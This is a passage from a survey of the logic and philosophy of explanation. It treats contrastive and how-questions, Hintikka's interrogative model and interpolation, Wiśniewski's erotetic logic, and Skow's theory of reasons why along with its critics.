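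Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and Determination*, divides contrastive questions in a similar way. "Why did Smith, rather than Jones, get paresis?" becomes two questions, one about why Smith got it instead of not getting it, and one about why Jones did not get it instead of getting it. Gijsbers calls this a *contrast of parallels*, which by definition requires that the cases turned out differently and that the same generalisation explains both. The therapy group meets neither condition, since everyone in it became an alcoholic and the therapist expects to hear different reasons. But we can still ask a separate question about each person, as Risjord suggests.

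Risjord's analysis seems workable but incomplete. "Because alcohol helped me relax" might be a good answer to why Maria started drinking too much instead of drinking moderately. But if everyone else in the group has the same reason, it does not give the therapist what she asked for. So Risjord must add that the answer to Maria's question has to differ from the answers to the other questions. Cross gets the same effect with a relevance relation that takes account of n.

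The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could accept Cross's theory for how-questions and use Risjord's reply to keep why-questions separate. This position looks unstable. We could equally say that the reptile question refers to the questions of how mammals and birds reproduce, and that it has no true foils. If Risjord's reply shows that why-questions never need contrast value 1, a similar reply seems to show that how-questions don't need it either. Cross would have to drop n, but he could still unify the two kinds of question with van Fraassen's triple.

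*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller 2018), which models how AI systems could explain their outputs, gives some independent support for why-questions with true foils. It distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is hypothetical, from "Why P but Q?", where Q actually happened in another situation. For example, a user might ask why a program classified one bird as a crow but another as a magpie. Both classifications took place, so the question fits contrast value 1.

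However, we can also ask about the two birds with a false foil: why did the program classify the first bird, rather than the second, as a crow? More generally, take a question with n = 0 and a single foil P₁. Its direct answers have the truth condition A ∧ P ∧ ¬P₁. If we replace the foil with its negation, ¬P₁, and set n = 1, the truth condition stays the same. This also works in the other direction and with any number of foils. So n is redundant as far as truth conditions go, provided we adjust R to keep the same cores relevant.

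This doesn't establish Risjord's claim. In the therapy group, the trick produces the false foil that Ben did *not* start drinking too much, but nobody wants to know why Maria started drinking too much in contrast to Ben's not doing so. The contrast value therefore shows whether the asker is comparing different outcomes or different routes to the same outcome, which the truth conditions leave out.

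### A contrast class with both kinds of foil

Cross's definition covers contrast classes whose foils are all false and classes whose foils are all true. The following test case, which is not from Cross or Risjord, mixes true and false foils. A counsellor knows that Maria's father also started drinking too much and that her sister never did. The counsellor asks Maria, "Why did you start drinking too much, in contrast to your father and your sister?"

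| Member of X | In fact | Required if n = 0 | Required if n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria started drinking too much | True | True | True |
| Her father started drinking too much | True | False | True |
| Her sister started drinking too much | False | False | True |

With n = 0 the question wrongly presupposes that the father did not start drinking too much, and with n = 1 that the sister did. Either way it has no true direct answer. By van Fraassen's rule it would not arise for the counsellor, who knows the facts about the family. Yet it is a sensible question, and Maria might answer that she lost her job, which never happened to her sister, and that her father's drinking began in the army.

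A defender of Cross could split this into one question about the father and another about the sister, but that would concede much to Risjord. Replacing the foil about the sister with its negation and setting n = 1 would get the truth conditions right, but it would treat the sister's sobriety as if it were another route to drinking too much.

It would be better to give each foil its own contrast value. A direct answer would then be true exactly when A and P are true, every foil with value 0 is false, and every foil with value 1 is true. Cross's questions are the special case where all foils have the same value. This change is small and in the spirit of his theory, so the mixed case reveals a gap in his definition rather than a mistake in the idea behind it.

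### Jaworski's separate logic

Unlike Cross, Jaworski (2009), in *The logic of how-questions*, gives separate accounts of several types of how-question. In one example, the captain of a police team asks headquarters how to disarm a bomb and receives the reply "Very carefully!" The captain wanted a method, but the reply describes a manner. Cross could say that the reply does not bear the captain's relevance relation to the topic. Jaworski tries to say in more detail what a person asking each type of question wants to know.

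A how-question of *manner* specifies something to describe and a scheme for describing it. Suppose someone asks how Madeleine played chess this morning. If the scheme concerns skill, the alternatives might be that her play was excellent, good, fair or poor; if it concerns style, that it was positional or tactical. A direct answer selects one of the alternatives, much as it does for "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?"

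How-questions of *method*, *means* and *mechanism* ask for a series of steps that contribute to an activity. Means can come before the end they serve, as when a traveller shows a passport before boarding a plane. The steps of a method or a mechanism take place during the activity. They are usually actions in a method, such as the steps of a dance, and processes in a mechanism, such as the changes an enzyme goes through when it catalyses a reaction. These questions presuppose that such a series exists. Someone who answers "By what method does one move one's leg?" with "One just does!" rejects that presupposition.

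For these questions a direct answer has the form "A by s₁, …, sₙ", where A is now the activity and the s's are the steps. The answer is true only if the steps are a method, means or mechanism for the activity. Cross's truth conditions contain no such requirement. Take Jaworski's question of how Judith killed Holofernes, and suppose that she gave him a slow poison and then cut off his head before it could work. She killed him and she gave him poison, so if R covers any attack on him, Cross's definition makes "by giving him poison" a true direct answer. On Jaworski's account it is false, because the poison was not the means by which she killed him.

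That is an advantage, but Jaworski does not say what makes something a means, and he grants that the difference between means and method is easier to understand than to characterise. His account also does not include foils, so it can represent the question of how DNA replicates but not the asker's wish to know what sets DNA apart from benzene.

Jaworski leaves open whether the differences between his types come from the word "how" or from the rest of the question. Sæbø (2016) addresses this in *"How" Questions and the Manner-Method Distinction*. When we say that Belle kissed the Beast tenderly, "tenderly" adds to the description of an event that "kissed the Beast" already describes. When we say that she turned him back into a prince by kissing him, "turned him back into a prince" doesn't specify what she did, and "by kissing him" adds that information. Sæbø concludes that "how" has the same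 type of meaning in both questions and that the difference lies in how it combines with the verb phrase. This fits Cross's aim of treating the two together, but it also suggests that grammar as well as context helps determine which kind of way a question asks about.

Jaworski's remaining type is harder for Cross to accommodate. A how-question of *cognitive resolution* asks for help with claims that seem not to fit together. For example, "How did you manage to notice a toddler in all that commotion?" suggests that noticing her was unlikely. Jaworski represents such a question as ⟨Z, Y, X, R_f⟩:

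- **Z**, the *focus*, contains what the asker finds surprising, here that you noticed her.
- **Y**, the *foreground*, contains the focus and the other claims the question brings up, here that there was a commotion.
- **X**, the *scene*, contains all of these and the background assumptions, including the assumption that the focus is improbable given the rest of the foreground.
- **R_f** is a falsification relation. A proposition bears it to the scene if its truth would make some member of the scene, outside the focus, false.

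A direct answer has the form "P because A", where P is what the focus states and A bears R_f to the scene. "Because she was wearing yellow pyjamas and everyone else was in grey" is an answer, since it shows that noticing her was less unlikely than it seemed. Hempel's puzzle about how a teaspoon could melt in a cup of punch is the same type of question.

These questions fail Cross's test. "In what way did you manage to notice her?" is about something else, such as whether you saw or heard her. Yet the answer about the pyjamas seems to explain something, and it begins with "because", which on Cross's theory signals a reason rather than a way. There is grammatical evidence that this "how" is unusual. Sandoval and Morzycki (2024), in *A Modal Analysis of Propositional How*, place it higher in the clause structure than the "how" of manner or method. Cross could reply that such questions are why-questions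 in different words, but he would then have to give up the rule that explanatory questions about reasons use "why" and those about ways use "how".

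## Why-questions in the logic of inquiry: Hintikka and Wiśniewski

Van Fraassen and Cross specify what a why-question means and what would answer it, but they don't describe how anyone gets from the question to the answer. For example, a guest who wonders why a teaspoon melted in a cup of hot punch has to find out something about the spoon. The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka and the Polish logician Andrzej Wiśniewski treat explaining as a process of answering a why-question by asking other, easier questions. Both also keep Hempel's idea that the finished explanation is a deduction.

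### Questions as requests for knowledge

Hintikka analyses a question as a request for knowledge. "Who called?" amounts to "Bring it about that I know who called". The words after "bring it about that" describe the state the asker wants to be in, which Hintikka calls the *desideratum* of the question. If one name is enough, and K stands for "the asker knows that", the desideratum is

∃x K(x called)

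In words, there is a particular person whom the asker knows to have called. In *Questions and Inferences*, Wiśniewski (2001) describes Hintikka's test for a *conclusive answer*: the reply and a description of what the asker already knows must together entail the desideratum.

Suppose the reply is "The new tenant called", and it is true. The asker now knows that the new tenant called, but may have no idea who the new tenant is. The reply is conclusive only if the asker also knows this:

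∃x K(x = the new tenant)

What the asker knows affects whether a reply is conclusive, but not whether it is a direct answer in Belnap and Steel's sense.

Koura (1988), in *An approach to why-questions*, extends this analysis to why-questions. Cox (2019), in *How why-interrogatives work*, counts Koura among those who think that "why" has the same kind of syntax as other question words, and Cox agrees. On Cox's own account "why" means roughly "for which reason", so the possible answers to "Why did Adam eat the apple?" all have the form "Adam ate the apple for reason r". For a view of this kind, the natural desideratum of "Why is it the case that P?" is

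∃r K(P for reason r)

"She called because of what the doctor told her" may then be conclusive for her brother, who knows what the doctor said, but not for a neighbour who doesn't. The reply is true and cites the right reason in both cases. The distinction is useful, but the formula leaves the notion of a reason unexplained, so it does not help us decide whether the flooding of the Nile could be a reason why she called.

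In their 1995 paper "Semantics and Pragmatics for Why-Questions", Hintikka and Ilpo Halonen claim that the general theory of questions "does not automatically accommodate" why-questions. According to Cox, they use this claim to argue for a version of the covering-law theory, on which we explain a fact by bringing it under a general law. Cox thinks the argument fails because why-questions work like other questions. Even if he is right about the grammar, reading "why" as "for which reason" leaves open what makes something a reason. Hintikka and Halonen at least propose that we have explained a fact when we can derive it in the right way.

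### The interrogative model

In Hintikka's *interrogative model of inquiry*, an inquirer starts with some premises and makes two kinds of move. As Wiśniewski describes them, a deductive move is drawing a conclusion from what is already established, and an interrogative move is asking a question. The answers become new premises. In science, they come from nature through observation and experiment. For example, *On the Logic of Why-Questions* (1984) describes a scientist who tests a theory by deriving consequences C₁, …, Cₙ from it and then asking whether each is true.

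Sintonen (1993), in *In Search of Explanations*, applies the model to explanation. An explanation is a derivation of the explanandum from the initial premises and nature's answers. Suppose the guest with the melted teaspoon knows a little about gallium, a silvery metal that melts just below 30 °C:

- Whatever is in a hot liquid becomes warmer than 30 °C.
- Whatever consists of gallium and becomes warmer than 30 °C melts.

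The guest asks nature whether the spoon is made of gallium and whether it was in a hot liquid. Both are yes-or-no questions, and neither contains the word "why". If both answers are yes, it follows that the spoon melted, and the guest has an explanation.

The finished deduction would also count as an explanation on Hempel's model. But Hempel starts from a complete set of premises, whereas Sintonen emphasises that explaining requires new information throughout, so strategy matters. The guest can't use the rules of deduction to decide to ask about gallium rather than the age of the cup.

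Batens and Meheus, in *On the Logic and Pragmatics of the Process of Explanation*, propose a method for finding the right questions by working backwards from the explanandum. They illustrate it with an artificial theory:

1. Everything that is both S and T is P.
2. Everything that is P and not Q is R.
3. Nothing that is P is R.
4. Everything that is T is R.

We want to explain why an object a is Q. Only law 2 mentions Q, and it implies that a is Q if a is P and not R. By law 3, whatever is P is not R, so it is enough that a is P. By law 1, a is P if it is both S and T. Batens and Meheus conclude that three initial conditions would each explain why a is Q: that a is P, that a is P and not R, and that a is both S and T. Each condition becomes a yes-or-no question. The method also shows that we don't need to test whether a is R, which might be expensive.

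However, the condition that a is both S and T should not be on the list. If a is both, it is P by law 1 and therefore not R by law 3, but it is also R by law 4. The theory therefore implies that nothing is both S and T. The explanandum does follow from the condition by laws 1 to 3, but because the condition contradicts the theory as a whole, the two together also entail that a is *not* Q. The mistake is easy to repair, but it shows that someone who works backwards one law at a time must also check each proposed condition against the whole theory.

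Batens and Meheus let us use everything we know to answer the yes-or-no questions, not just the explanatory theory. The guest could identify gallium by a chemical test unrelated to melting. Their one exception is that we may not rely on the explanandum to establish the initial condition. This seems too strict as a general rule, because a hunter who sees fresh tracks may infer that a deer passed, and the deer's passing explains the tracks.

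### How a derivation yields a covering law

Critics of Hempel and Oppenheim objected that people often explain things without stating a law. Hintikka and Halonen can reply that the explainer does not need to state a covering law, because a suitable derivation guarantees that there is one. Their argument uses the *interpolation theorem*, which William Craig proved in 1957. If A entails B, there is a sentence I, the *interpolant*, such that A entails I, I entails B, and every name and predicate in I occurs in both A and B. (The interpolant may have to be a trivial truth or a contradiction if A and B share no vocabulary.)

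Let F be a theory, let G(b) describe the facts about a particular object b, and let P(b) be the explanandum. We make three assumptions:

- F and G(b) together entail P(b).
- The name b does not occur in F.
- The predicate P does not occur in G(b).

The covering law then follows in five steps.

1. Since F and G(b) together entail P(b), G(b) by itself entails the conditional F → P(b).
2. By Craig's theorem there is an interpolant between them. G(b) entails it, and it entails F → P(b).
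3. P does not occur in G(b), so it does not occur in the interpolant. The name b may occur there, so we write the interpolant as H(b).
4. Since H(b) entails F → P(b), F entails H(b) → P(b).
5. F does not mention b, so whatever it entails about b it entails about everything. F therefore entails ∀x(H(x) → P(x)).

The result is a deduction of the kind Hempel described:

G(b) ⊢ H(b)  F ⊢ ∀x(H(x) → P(x))

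Suppose the guest's information G(b) is that the spoon consists of gallium, that Aunt Ida gave it as a wedding present, and that it was in this punch, which is a hot liquid. An interpolant cannot contain terms for Aunt Ida, weddings or this particular punch, because they do not occur in the theory, or the term "warmer than 30 °C", because it occurs only in the theory. One interpolant is "The spoon consists of gallium and was in some hot liquid", and the covering law is that whatever consists of gallium and is in a hot liquid melts. The guest has explained the melting by a law that was not among the premises and that omits the irrelevant details.

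Both assumptions about vocabulary are needed. If F could mention b, it might be a statement about this spoon alone, and step 5 would fail. If G(b) could contain P, it might include the statement that the spoon melted. H could then be P itself, and the covering law would be that whatever melts melts. Hintikka and Halonen's *Interpolation as explanation* (1999) states this requirement more generally: we must be able to separate the concepts in the explanandum that occur only in the theory (here, P) from those that occur only in the information about the situation (here, b).

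They add that the theorem applies in two ways, each yielding an explanation with its own covering law. The derivation above starts from the facts, and its interpolant describes the spoon. We can also start from the theory, since F entails the conditional G(b) → P(b). The interpolant is then a consequence of the theory that does not mention b, and together with the facts it entails the explanandum. In the spoon example, the law about gallium in hot liquids can be the covering law in both explanations, but in general the two laws need not be the same.

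Two further assumptions keep the result from being empty. F must not entail by itself that everything is P, since otherwise H could be a condition that everything trivially meets. F and G(b) must also be consistent. In Batens and Meheus's example, the theory entails that everything that is both S and T is Q, but also that nothing is both S and T, so the generalisation cannot cover any actual case.

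### What the result shows about laws

The interpolation result gives Hempel a good reply to the complaint that a physicist may explain an event with a large theory that is not a list of if-then statements, and may never formulate the generalisation that covers the event. If the theory and the facts entail the explanandum and meet the conditions, the generalisation exists anyway.

The theorem assumes a deduction from the start, so it does not show that every explanation depends on a law. Nobody has a theory that, together with the mother's illness, entails that her daughter called. A critic who thinks "because her mother was ill" is a complete explanation can accept the theorem without changing that view.

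The generalisation may also fail to be a law. Let F be "The Morning Star is a planet" and let G(b) be "The Evening Star is the Morning Star". Together they entail that the Evening Star is a planet. Since F does not mention the Evening Star and G(b) does not contain "planet", the theorem applies, and F entails the covering generalisation that everything identical to the Morning Star is a planet. This has the form of a law but only restates a fact about one object. If F is a law of nature, the generalisation is presumably lawlike too, but then we must already know which statements are laws, and Hempel and Oppenheim could not define lawhood either.

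The pole and the wire raise the old problem of explanatory direction. Let F be the relevant geometry, and let G(b) state that a taut 50-foot wire runs from the top of pole b to a point on the ground 30 feet from the pole's foot. An inquirer could establish both facts by asking nature. All the conditions hold, so there is a covering generalisation, and the wire "explains" the height of the pole.

Hintikka and Halonen describe the interpolant as a kind of explanation of why one sentence follows from another, since it summarises how the two interact. That description is accurate. In the pole example, the interpolant explains very well why the height *follows* from the facts about the wire, but it does not explain why the pole is 40 feet high.

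Hitchcock, in *And Away from a Theory of Explanation Itself*, makes a similar assessment of a later paper by Halonen and Hintikka. He thinks it combines good ideas elegantly, and he expects readers who still favour Hempel's approach to value it. But he thinks it does not overcome the familiar counterexamples to the D-N model. Hintikka (2012), in *Logical Explanations*, acknowledges that if explaining an event means pointing out its cause, pure logic has little to do with explanation. The interrogative model improves on Hempel's account of how we get our premises, but it gives no new reason to reject the causal view.

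### Evocation and erotetic implication

Wiśniewski's *inferential erotetic logic* concerns how we arrive at questions. He thinks this often resembles drawing a conclusion. We may arrive at a question from statements we accept or from another question we are trying to answer, and he defines one relation for each case.

Both definitions use a generalised notion of entailment. A set of statements X *multiple-conclusion entails* a set Y if, whenever everything in X is true, at least one member of Y is true. For example, "Jones lives in Italy, Spain or Germany" multiple-conclusion entails the set of its three alternatives, although it does not entail any one of them.

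X **evokes** a question Q if and only if:

1. X multiple-conclusion entails the set of direct answers to Q.
2. X does not entail any single direct answer to Q.

The first condition guarantees that Q has a true direct answer if the statements in X are true. The second ensures that X does not already entail a direct answer. The statement about Jones therefore evokes "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" But "If Andrew is rich, he is happy" and "Andrew is rich" do not evoke "Is Andrew happy?", because they entail that he is. The statements in X may be false, and then the question they evoke may have no true answer.

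The second relation links two questions. Q **implies** Q₁ on the basis of X if and only if:

1. Each direct answer to Q, together with X, multiple-conclusion entails the set of direct answers to Q₁.
2. Each direct answer to Q₁, together with X, multiple-conclusion entails some non-empty set that contains some but not all of the direct answers to Q.

The first condition guarantees that Q₁ has a true direct answer if Q has one and X is true. The second requires every answer to Q₁ to narrow down the answers to Q. In Wiśniewski's example, we want to know whether Andrew left for Paris, London or Moscow. We know that he departed in the morning or in the evening, that a morning departure means Paris or London, and that an evening departure means Moscow. Our question then implies "Did Andrew depart in the morning or in the evening?" If the answer is "in the evening", we know that he left for Moscow,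 while "in the morning" still leaves both Paris and London possible.

By contrast, "Did Andrew leave for Chicago or New York?" does not imply "Did Andrew leave for the US?" The answer "yes" would not rule out either city.

Batens and Meheus use a weaker standard, on which a question is worth deriving if at least one of its answers would help. Suppose we want to know whether the spoon melts below 40 °C, and we know that it does if it consists of gallium. They would let us ask whether it consists of gallium. Wiśniewski's definition excludes this question because "no" would leave the original question open, since some alloys also melt below 40 °C. Wiśniewski's relation guarantees progress, but people looking for an explanation often have to ask questions whose answers may not help. Cordes (2021) reports in *Asking and Answering* that David Hitchcock found in a pilot study that the arguments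 people give for questions do not always follow the pattern of evocation or erotetic implication.

### Possible answers, relative to a hypothesis

Neither definition applies directly to a why-question, because both require a set of direct answers. Wiśniewski mentions why-questions among the standard examples of questions for which it may make no sense to speak of such a set. But we can get a set of candidate answers if we first adopt a hypothesis about what could make the topic true.

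In *Erotetic logic and explanation by abnormic hypotheses*, Wiśniewski (1999) takes the idea of an *abnormic hypothesis* from Bromberger. Such a hypothesis has the form of an abnormic law, which states a general rule with all its exceptions, but it may be false. Wiśniewski defines a *possible correct answer* to a why-question relative to an abnormic hypothesis H and a body of background knowledge K. K may also contain errors, but H must be consistent with the relevant parts of K.

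Consider "Why does *château* form its plural by adding *x*?" The general rule is that French nouns add *s*. Let H list the exceptions, and let it include the clause that a noun adds *x* if and only if it meets one of these conditions:

- **A.** It ends in *-eu* and is not an exception such as *pneu*.
- **B.** It ends in *-au* and is not an exception such as *landau*.
- **C.** It is one of seven nouns in *-ou*, such as *chou* and *genou*.

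K must contain the information that *château* is a French noun and that a noun that adds *x* does not add *s*. Wiśniewski shows that each condition that H pairs with the outcome then supplies a possible correct answer, so here there are three. Any of these answers, together with H and the fact that *château* is a French noun, entails that its plural adds *x*. If the premises are true, we have a D-N explanation.

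This gives Bromberger's theory the account of false answers it lacked. "Because it ends in *-eu*, and is not an exception" is a possible correct answer to the question about *château*, though false. "Because the Nile floods in summer" is not a possible correct answer relative to this hypothesis.

The drawback is that bad hypotheses also supply possible answers. Bromberger's fourth clause excluded an answer if a law completes a broader rule, but Wiśniewski's result requires no such test. One such hypothesis is that no upright pole with a taut 50-foot wire from its top to level ground is 40 feet high unless the wire meets the ground 30 feet from the pole's foot. This has the right form and fits what we know about geometry. So "because the wire meets the ground 30 feet from its foot" seems to be a possible correct answer to the question about the pole's height, and a measurement would confirm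 that the wire meets the ground there.

### The search procedure

To find out which possible answer to accept, Wiśniewski turns the why-question into a series of yes-or-no questions. Let c be *château*.

1. **Derive the disjunction.** H, the fact that c is a French noun, and the fact that its plural adds *x* together entail Ac ∨ Bc ∨ Cc.
2. **Ask which alternative is true.** The disjunction evokes the question whose direct answers are Ac, Bc and Cc. It guarantees that one of them is true but does not entail any of them.
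3. **Ask about the first alternative.** On the basis of the disjunction, the question in step 2 implies "Is it the case that Ac?" If the answer is yes, the search is over. If it is no, only Bc and Cc remain. *Château* does not end in *-eu*, so the answer is no.
4. **Ask about the next.** On the basis of the disjunction and the answer "no" in step 3, the question in step 2 implies "Is it the case that Bc?" *Château* ends in *-au* and is not an exception, so the answer is yes.

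We can now accept "because it ends in *-au*, and is not an exception" as the answer to the why-question. We also have some further confirmation of H, since the noun met one of the conditions H lists. The steps would be the same for harder questions. With Bromberger's law about gases, for example, a chemist asking why a sample expanded would check the four conditions on temperature and pressure one at a time.

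The procedure can also count against a hypothesis. Suppose we ask why the plural of *chou* is *choux* and use Bromberger's uncorrected list, on which nouns in *-ou* add *x* except for *chou*, *genou* and a few others. We then get three negative answers:

| Question about *chou* | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does it end in *-eu*? | No |
| Does it end in *-au*? | No |
| Does it end in *-ou* without being one of the exceptions? | No |

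One of these answers should have been yes if the hypothesis were correct, so we must revise it. In this case we should move *chou* and the other exceptions to the list of nouns that add *x*, and remove the other nouns ending in *-ou* from that list.

After two negative answers in such a series, the statements we have accepted entail that *chou* ends in *-ou* and is not an exception. They do not evoke the third and last question, because they already entail an answer to it. The question is still implied in Wiśniewski's sense, but the answer "no" satisfies the second condition only because it contradicts the premises. We have to ask the question anyway, because an inquirer who deduced the third alternative instead would never discover that the hypothesis was wrong.

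The same danger arises when a hypothesis pairs an outcome with only one condition. On Bromberger's list, a noun changes its ending to *-aux* if and only if it ends in *-al* and is not an exception. Wiśniewski observes that here the hypothesis and the topic entail the answer, so we need not ask anything further. We can deduce from the plural *chevaux* that *cheval* ends in *-al*. But by the same reasoning we would conclude from *travaux* that *travail* ends in *-al*, which it does not. Batens and Meheus's rule against relying on the explanandum would prevent this mistake. The rule is too strict as a condition on explaining, but it is good advice for anyone who also wants to test the hypothesis.

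### What the inquirer must already know

In the interrogative model, the inquirer starts with a theory and does not need a list of possible answers. The guest could derive the explanation of the melted spoon without having considered "because it is gallium in a hot liquid" as a candidate. The derivation also yields the covering law. But the theory and nature's answers must together entail the explanandum, and the model alone does not specify which questions to ask.

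Wiśniewski's inquirer needs more specific knowledge at the start. An abnormic hypothesis contains every condition that could lead to the outcome, so anyone who has one already has the possible answers and only has to find out which is true. But this knowledge also gives the inquirer a definite series of questions to work through. The account fits a mechanic with a checklist, or a doctor with a list of possible diagnoses, well.

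Hintikka's notion of a conclusive answer adds a requirement about the person who receives the explanation. Suppose the host tells the guest that the spoon melted because it consists of the element with atomic number 31. The reply is true and refers to the right metal, but a guest who does not know which element that is still cannot say what the spoon consists of.

In 1609 Kepler had no theory from which elliptical orbits followed and no list of conditions under which a planet would move in an ellipse, so he could not yet have started a search like the mechanic's or the guest's. Wiśniewski advises someone who lacks a suitable hypothesis to try to infer one from what they know, but he grants that no recipe works in every case.

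## Skow: answers to why-questions as reasons why

Neither Hintikka nor Wiśniewski says what makes something a reason, so on both their accounts the wire can still explain the height of the pole. Bradford Skow tries to fill this gap in *Reasons Why* (2016), where he argues that the reasons why an event happened are always its causes or its grounds. Unlike van Fraassen, who lets context determine the relevance relation, Skow allows only these two relations, whoever is asking.

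### Causes and grounds

Skow thinks a theory of explanation should be a theory of answers to why-questions, because science needs only the answers. Philosophers of science don't, in his view, also need a theory of explaining, which is something people do with words. Kappes (2023) imagines a bad teacher who makes students memorise a sentence about why the heavenly bodies move as they do, along with a law of gravitation they can't follow. The teacher has told them why the bodies move that way but hasn't explained it. Kappes objects to Skow that science also aims at understanding, which may be right but doesn't settle what a true answer contains.

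Answers to why-questions can take the form "P because Q" or "A reason why P is that Q", and Skow builds his theory on the second. *Reasons Why in Normative Explanation* (Väyrynen 2019) reports that, for Skow, a complete answer lists every reason why the event happened and adds that there are no others. Belnap described the same kind of closed list for "Who called?", with callers in place of reasons.

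Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, starts from the rule that a fact is a reason why an event happened if and only if it is a cause of the event. For example, someone's lighting the fuse is a reason why the bomb went off because it caused the explosion. But some reasons are not causes. When a room gets warmer because the average kinetic energy of its molecules goes up, the rise in temperature consists in the rise in energy, so the rise in energy does not cause it. Philosophers say that the rise in energy *grounds* the rise in temperature. Skow therefore counts both causes and grounds as reasons why.

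Skow's account gives plausible results for the earlier examples. "She called because the Nile floods in summer" has the right form for an answer, but it is false, since the flood neither caused nor grounded the call. If her mother was ill but she called about something else, "because her mother was ill" is also false. And a wire that someone attached to a finished pole did not cause or ground the pole's height.

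Skow's theory covers only facts that correspond to concrete events. In a review of *Reasons Why*, Pincock (2017) finds it puzzling that Skow says so little about questions such as why all whales are mammals. Hempel and Oppenheim's question about why the planets move in ellipses also seems to fall outside the theory, because it asks about a general pattern.

### The struck match

Suppose a child asks why the lights came on, and you say that you flipped the switch. The child asks "Why?" again. Skow points out in *What are we asking when we ask why?* (2016) that the child may want to know why you flipped the switch, or why your flipping it is the reason the lights came on. To answer the latter question, you must give a reason why something is a reason, which Skow calls a *second-level* reason.

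| Level | Question | A reason |
|---|---|---|
| First | Why did the match light? | Someone struck it. |
| Second | Why is the striking a reason why the match lit? | Certain physical laws connect striking with lighting. |

A second-level reason need not also be a first-level reason. In Skow's example, Jill throws a rock at a window, and Joan sticks out her mitt and catches it. One reason why the window stayed intact is that Joan stuck out her mitt, but this is a reason only because Jill threw the rock. Jill's throw is not itself a reason why the window stayed intact.

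### The diagnosis of the D-N model

The D-N model requires a law in every explanation. Skow thinks Hempel's mistake was to treat laws, which are second-level reasons, as first-level ones. Suppose a rock hits the ground at 4.4 metres per second, and someone asks why. A natural reply is that it fell from a height of one metre, and that impact speed *s* depends on the height *d* and the acceleration of free fall *g*:

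s = √(2dg)

Skow agrees that this is a good response but distinguishes good responses from answers. If Sally asks whether Caleb is coming to the party, "He's sick" is a good response, but only "yes" and "no" are answers. "He's sick" answers the question she would ask next. In the same way, the height answers the question about the rock, and the law answers the follow-up question of why the height matters.

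Skow admits that he has no direct argument that laws are never first-level reasons. He asks instead why anyone should think they are. The story about Jill and Joan shows only that a second-level reason need not also be a first-level reason, so someone who sides with Hempel may reasonably ask for a further argument.

Kappes argues that if the law connecting the striking to the lighting were itself a reason why the match lit, something would have to connect the law to the lighting. That connection would be a further reason, which would need its own connection, and so on. These endless further reasons would explain nothing, though they would not produce a contradiction. This seems to me the best case for keeping most laws at the second level.

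Kappes also shows that Skow is wrong to say that first-level reasons for events must correspond to events. When a physicist comes to know a law, the law partly grounds her knowledge, so it is a first-level reason why she came to know it. This exception does not undermine Skow's account, because the law is still a ground.

Pincock thinks the charge of confusion is unfair to the philosopher James Woodward, who also includes generalisations in explanations. Pincock argues that if part of what it is for C to cause E is that some regularity holds, the regularity can be part of a reason why E happened. Kappes replies that part of what it is for C to cause E is presumably that C is an event, yet nobody would give that as a reason why E happened. Kappes's reply answers the argument, but Pincock is still right that the dispute is about what reasons are and need not involve confusion.

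### Sex ratios and bridges

Skow uses the two levels to defend his theory against explanations that seem to cite no causes. One is the biologist R. A. Fisher's account of why there are about as many men as women. If males outnumber females, parents who tend to have daughters can expect more grandchildren, so that tendency spreads until the numbers are equal. The reverse happens if females outnumber males. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that this is not a causal explanation, because it shows that the ratio would be about 1:1 whatever the earlier ratios had been, unless the population had only one sex.

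Skow replies that the cause is that the population never consisted of only one sex. Fisher's claims about what would have happened are second-level reasons. Without hearing those claims, few people would believe that such an unspecific fact was the cause, which is why Fisher's response was so valuable.

In Marc Lange's example, Jones tries to cross every bridge in Königsberg exactly once and fails. A walker leaves each landmass as often as he enters it, except where the walk starts or ends. The walk is therefore possible only if all the landmasses, or all but two, have an even number of bridges. In Königsberg all four had an odd number. According to Skow, the arrangement of the bridges is a reason why Jones failed, because it caused his failure. The theorem about when such a walk is possible is a reason why the arrangement is a reason why he failed.

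### From two levels to one: the oxygen

A match also needs oxygen to light. In 2016 and 2017 Skow placed the presence of oxygen at both levels. It is a reason why the match lit, and it is also a reason why the striking is a reason why the match lit, since the striking would not have lit the match without oxygen.

Skow changed his mind in *Causation, Explanation, and the Metaphysics of Aspect* (2018), where he argues that only events, in which something does something, can be causes. The room's containing oxygen is a state, so on this view it is not a cause of the match's lighting, and it is clearly not a ground. Skow still holds that every reason why an event happened is either a cause or a ground of it, so he concludes that the oxygen is a reason why striking the match caused it to light, but not a reason why the match lit.

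But people do cite such conditions when they answer why-questions. In Skow's example, Jones strikes a match in front of Smith and it sparkles. Smith asks why it sparkled, and Jones says that it is coated with compound X. Skow thinks Smith's question is short for "Why did the match sparkle *as a result of being struck*?" In his view, the coating is a reason why the match sparkled as a result of being struck, but not a reason why it sparkled.

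This is plausible when both people have just watched the striking. However, Skow's general case for excluding states depends on the difference between English verbs like "contain" and those like "strike". Alastair Wilson, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that English grammar is a reliable guide to what can cause what, and notes that Skow does not look at other languages.

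The change also seems to undermine Skow's reply to Lange. The arrangement of the bridges is a state, so on the 2018 theory it did not cause Jones to fail. Skow could treat it as a reason why Jones's walk had the result it did, which would make this a *structural explanation*, one that cites something's structure to answer why it had certain causes or effects. But then the first-level answer to "Why did Jones fail?" would have to be something Jones did, such as taking a certain route, whereas most people would say the answer is the arrangement of the bridges.

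### Lawler: can an answer include a law?

Lawler (2019), in *Levels of reasons why and answers to why questions*, grants Skow that only causes and grounds, not laws, are first-level reasons, but argues that his conclusions about answers to why-questions don't follow from this.

1. Hempel and others include laws in answers to why-questions.
2. Skow infers that they mistake laws for first-level reasons.
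3. The inference needs a further premise, that correct answers contain only first-level reasons.
4. Someone who rejects this premise can agree that laws are second-level reasons and still include them in answers. So Hempel need not have confused the levels.
5. If the premise is false, so is Skow's claim that correct answers cite only causes or grounds.

Lawler finds two arguments in Skow's work for the premise and rejects both. The first is that the law answers a follow-up question. But if you say that you parked next to Juliana's house, the only one in the street with a blue roof, the remark about the roof answers the follow-up question of how to recognise the house and is still part of the answer to where you parked. The second is that the law does not answer the original question by itself. But "I swam five metres" does not answer "How did you rescue her?" by itself either, and it can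 still be part of the answer.

She then argues that the premise is false. In an example of Lange's, a mother, Jane, fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children. For Skow, the complete answer is that she has three children and 23 strawberries. Lawler considers two views of answers:

- **Answers are always answers for someone.** The short answer will not satisfy a person who doesn't know that three does not divide 23. A complete answer for that person should include this fact.
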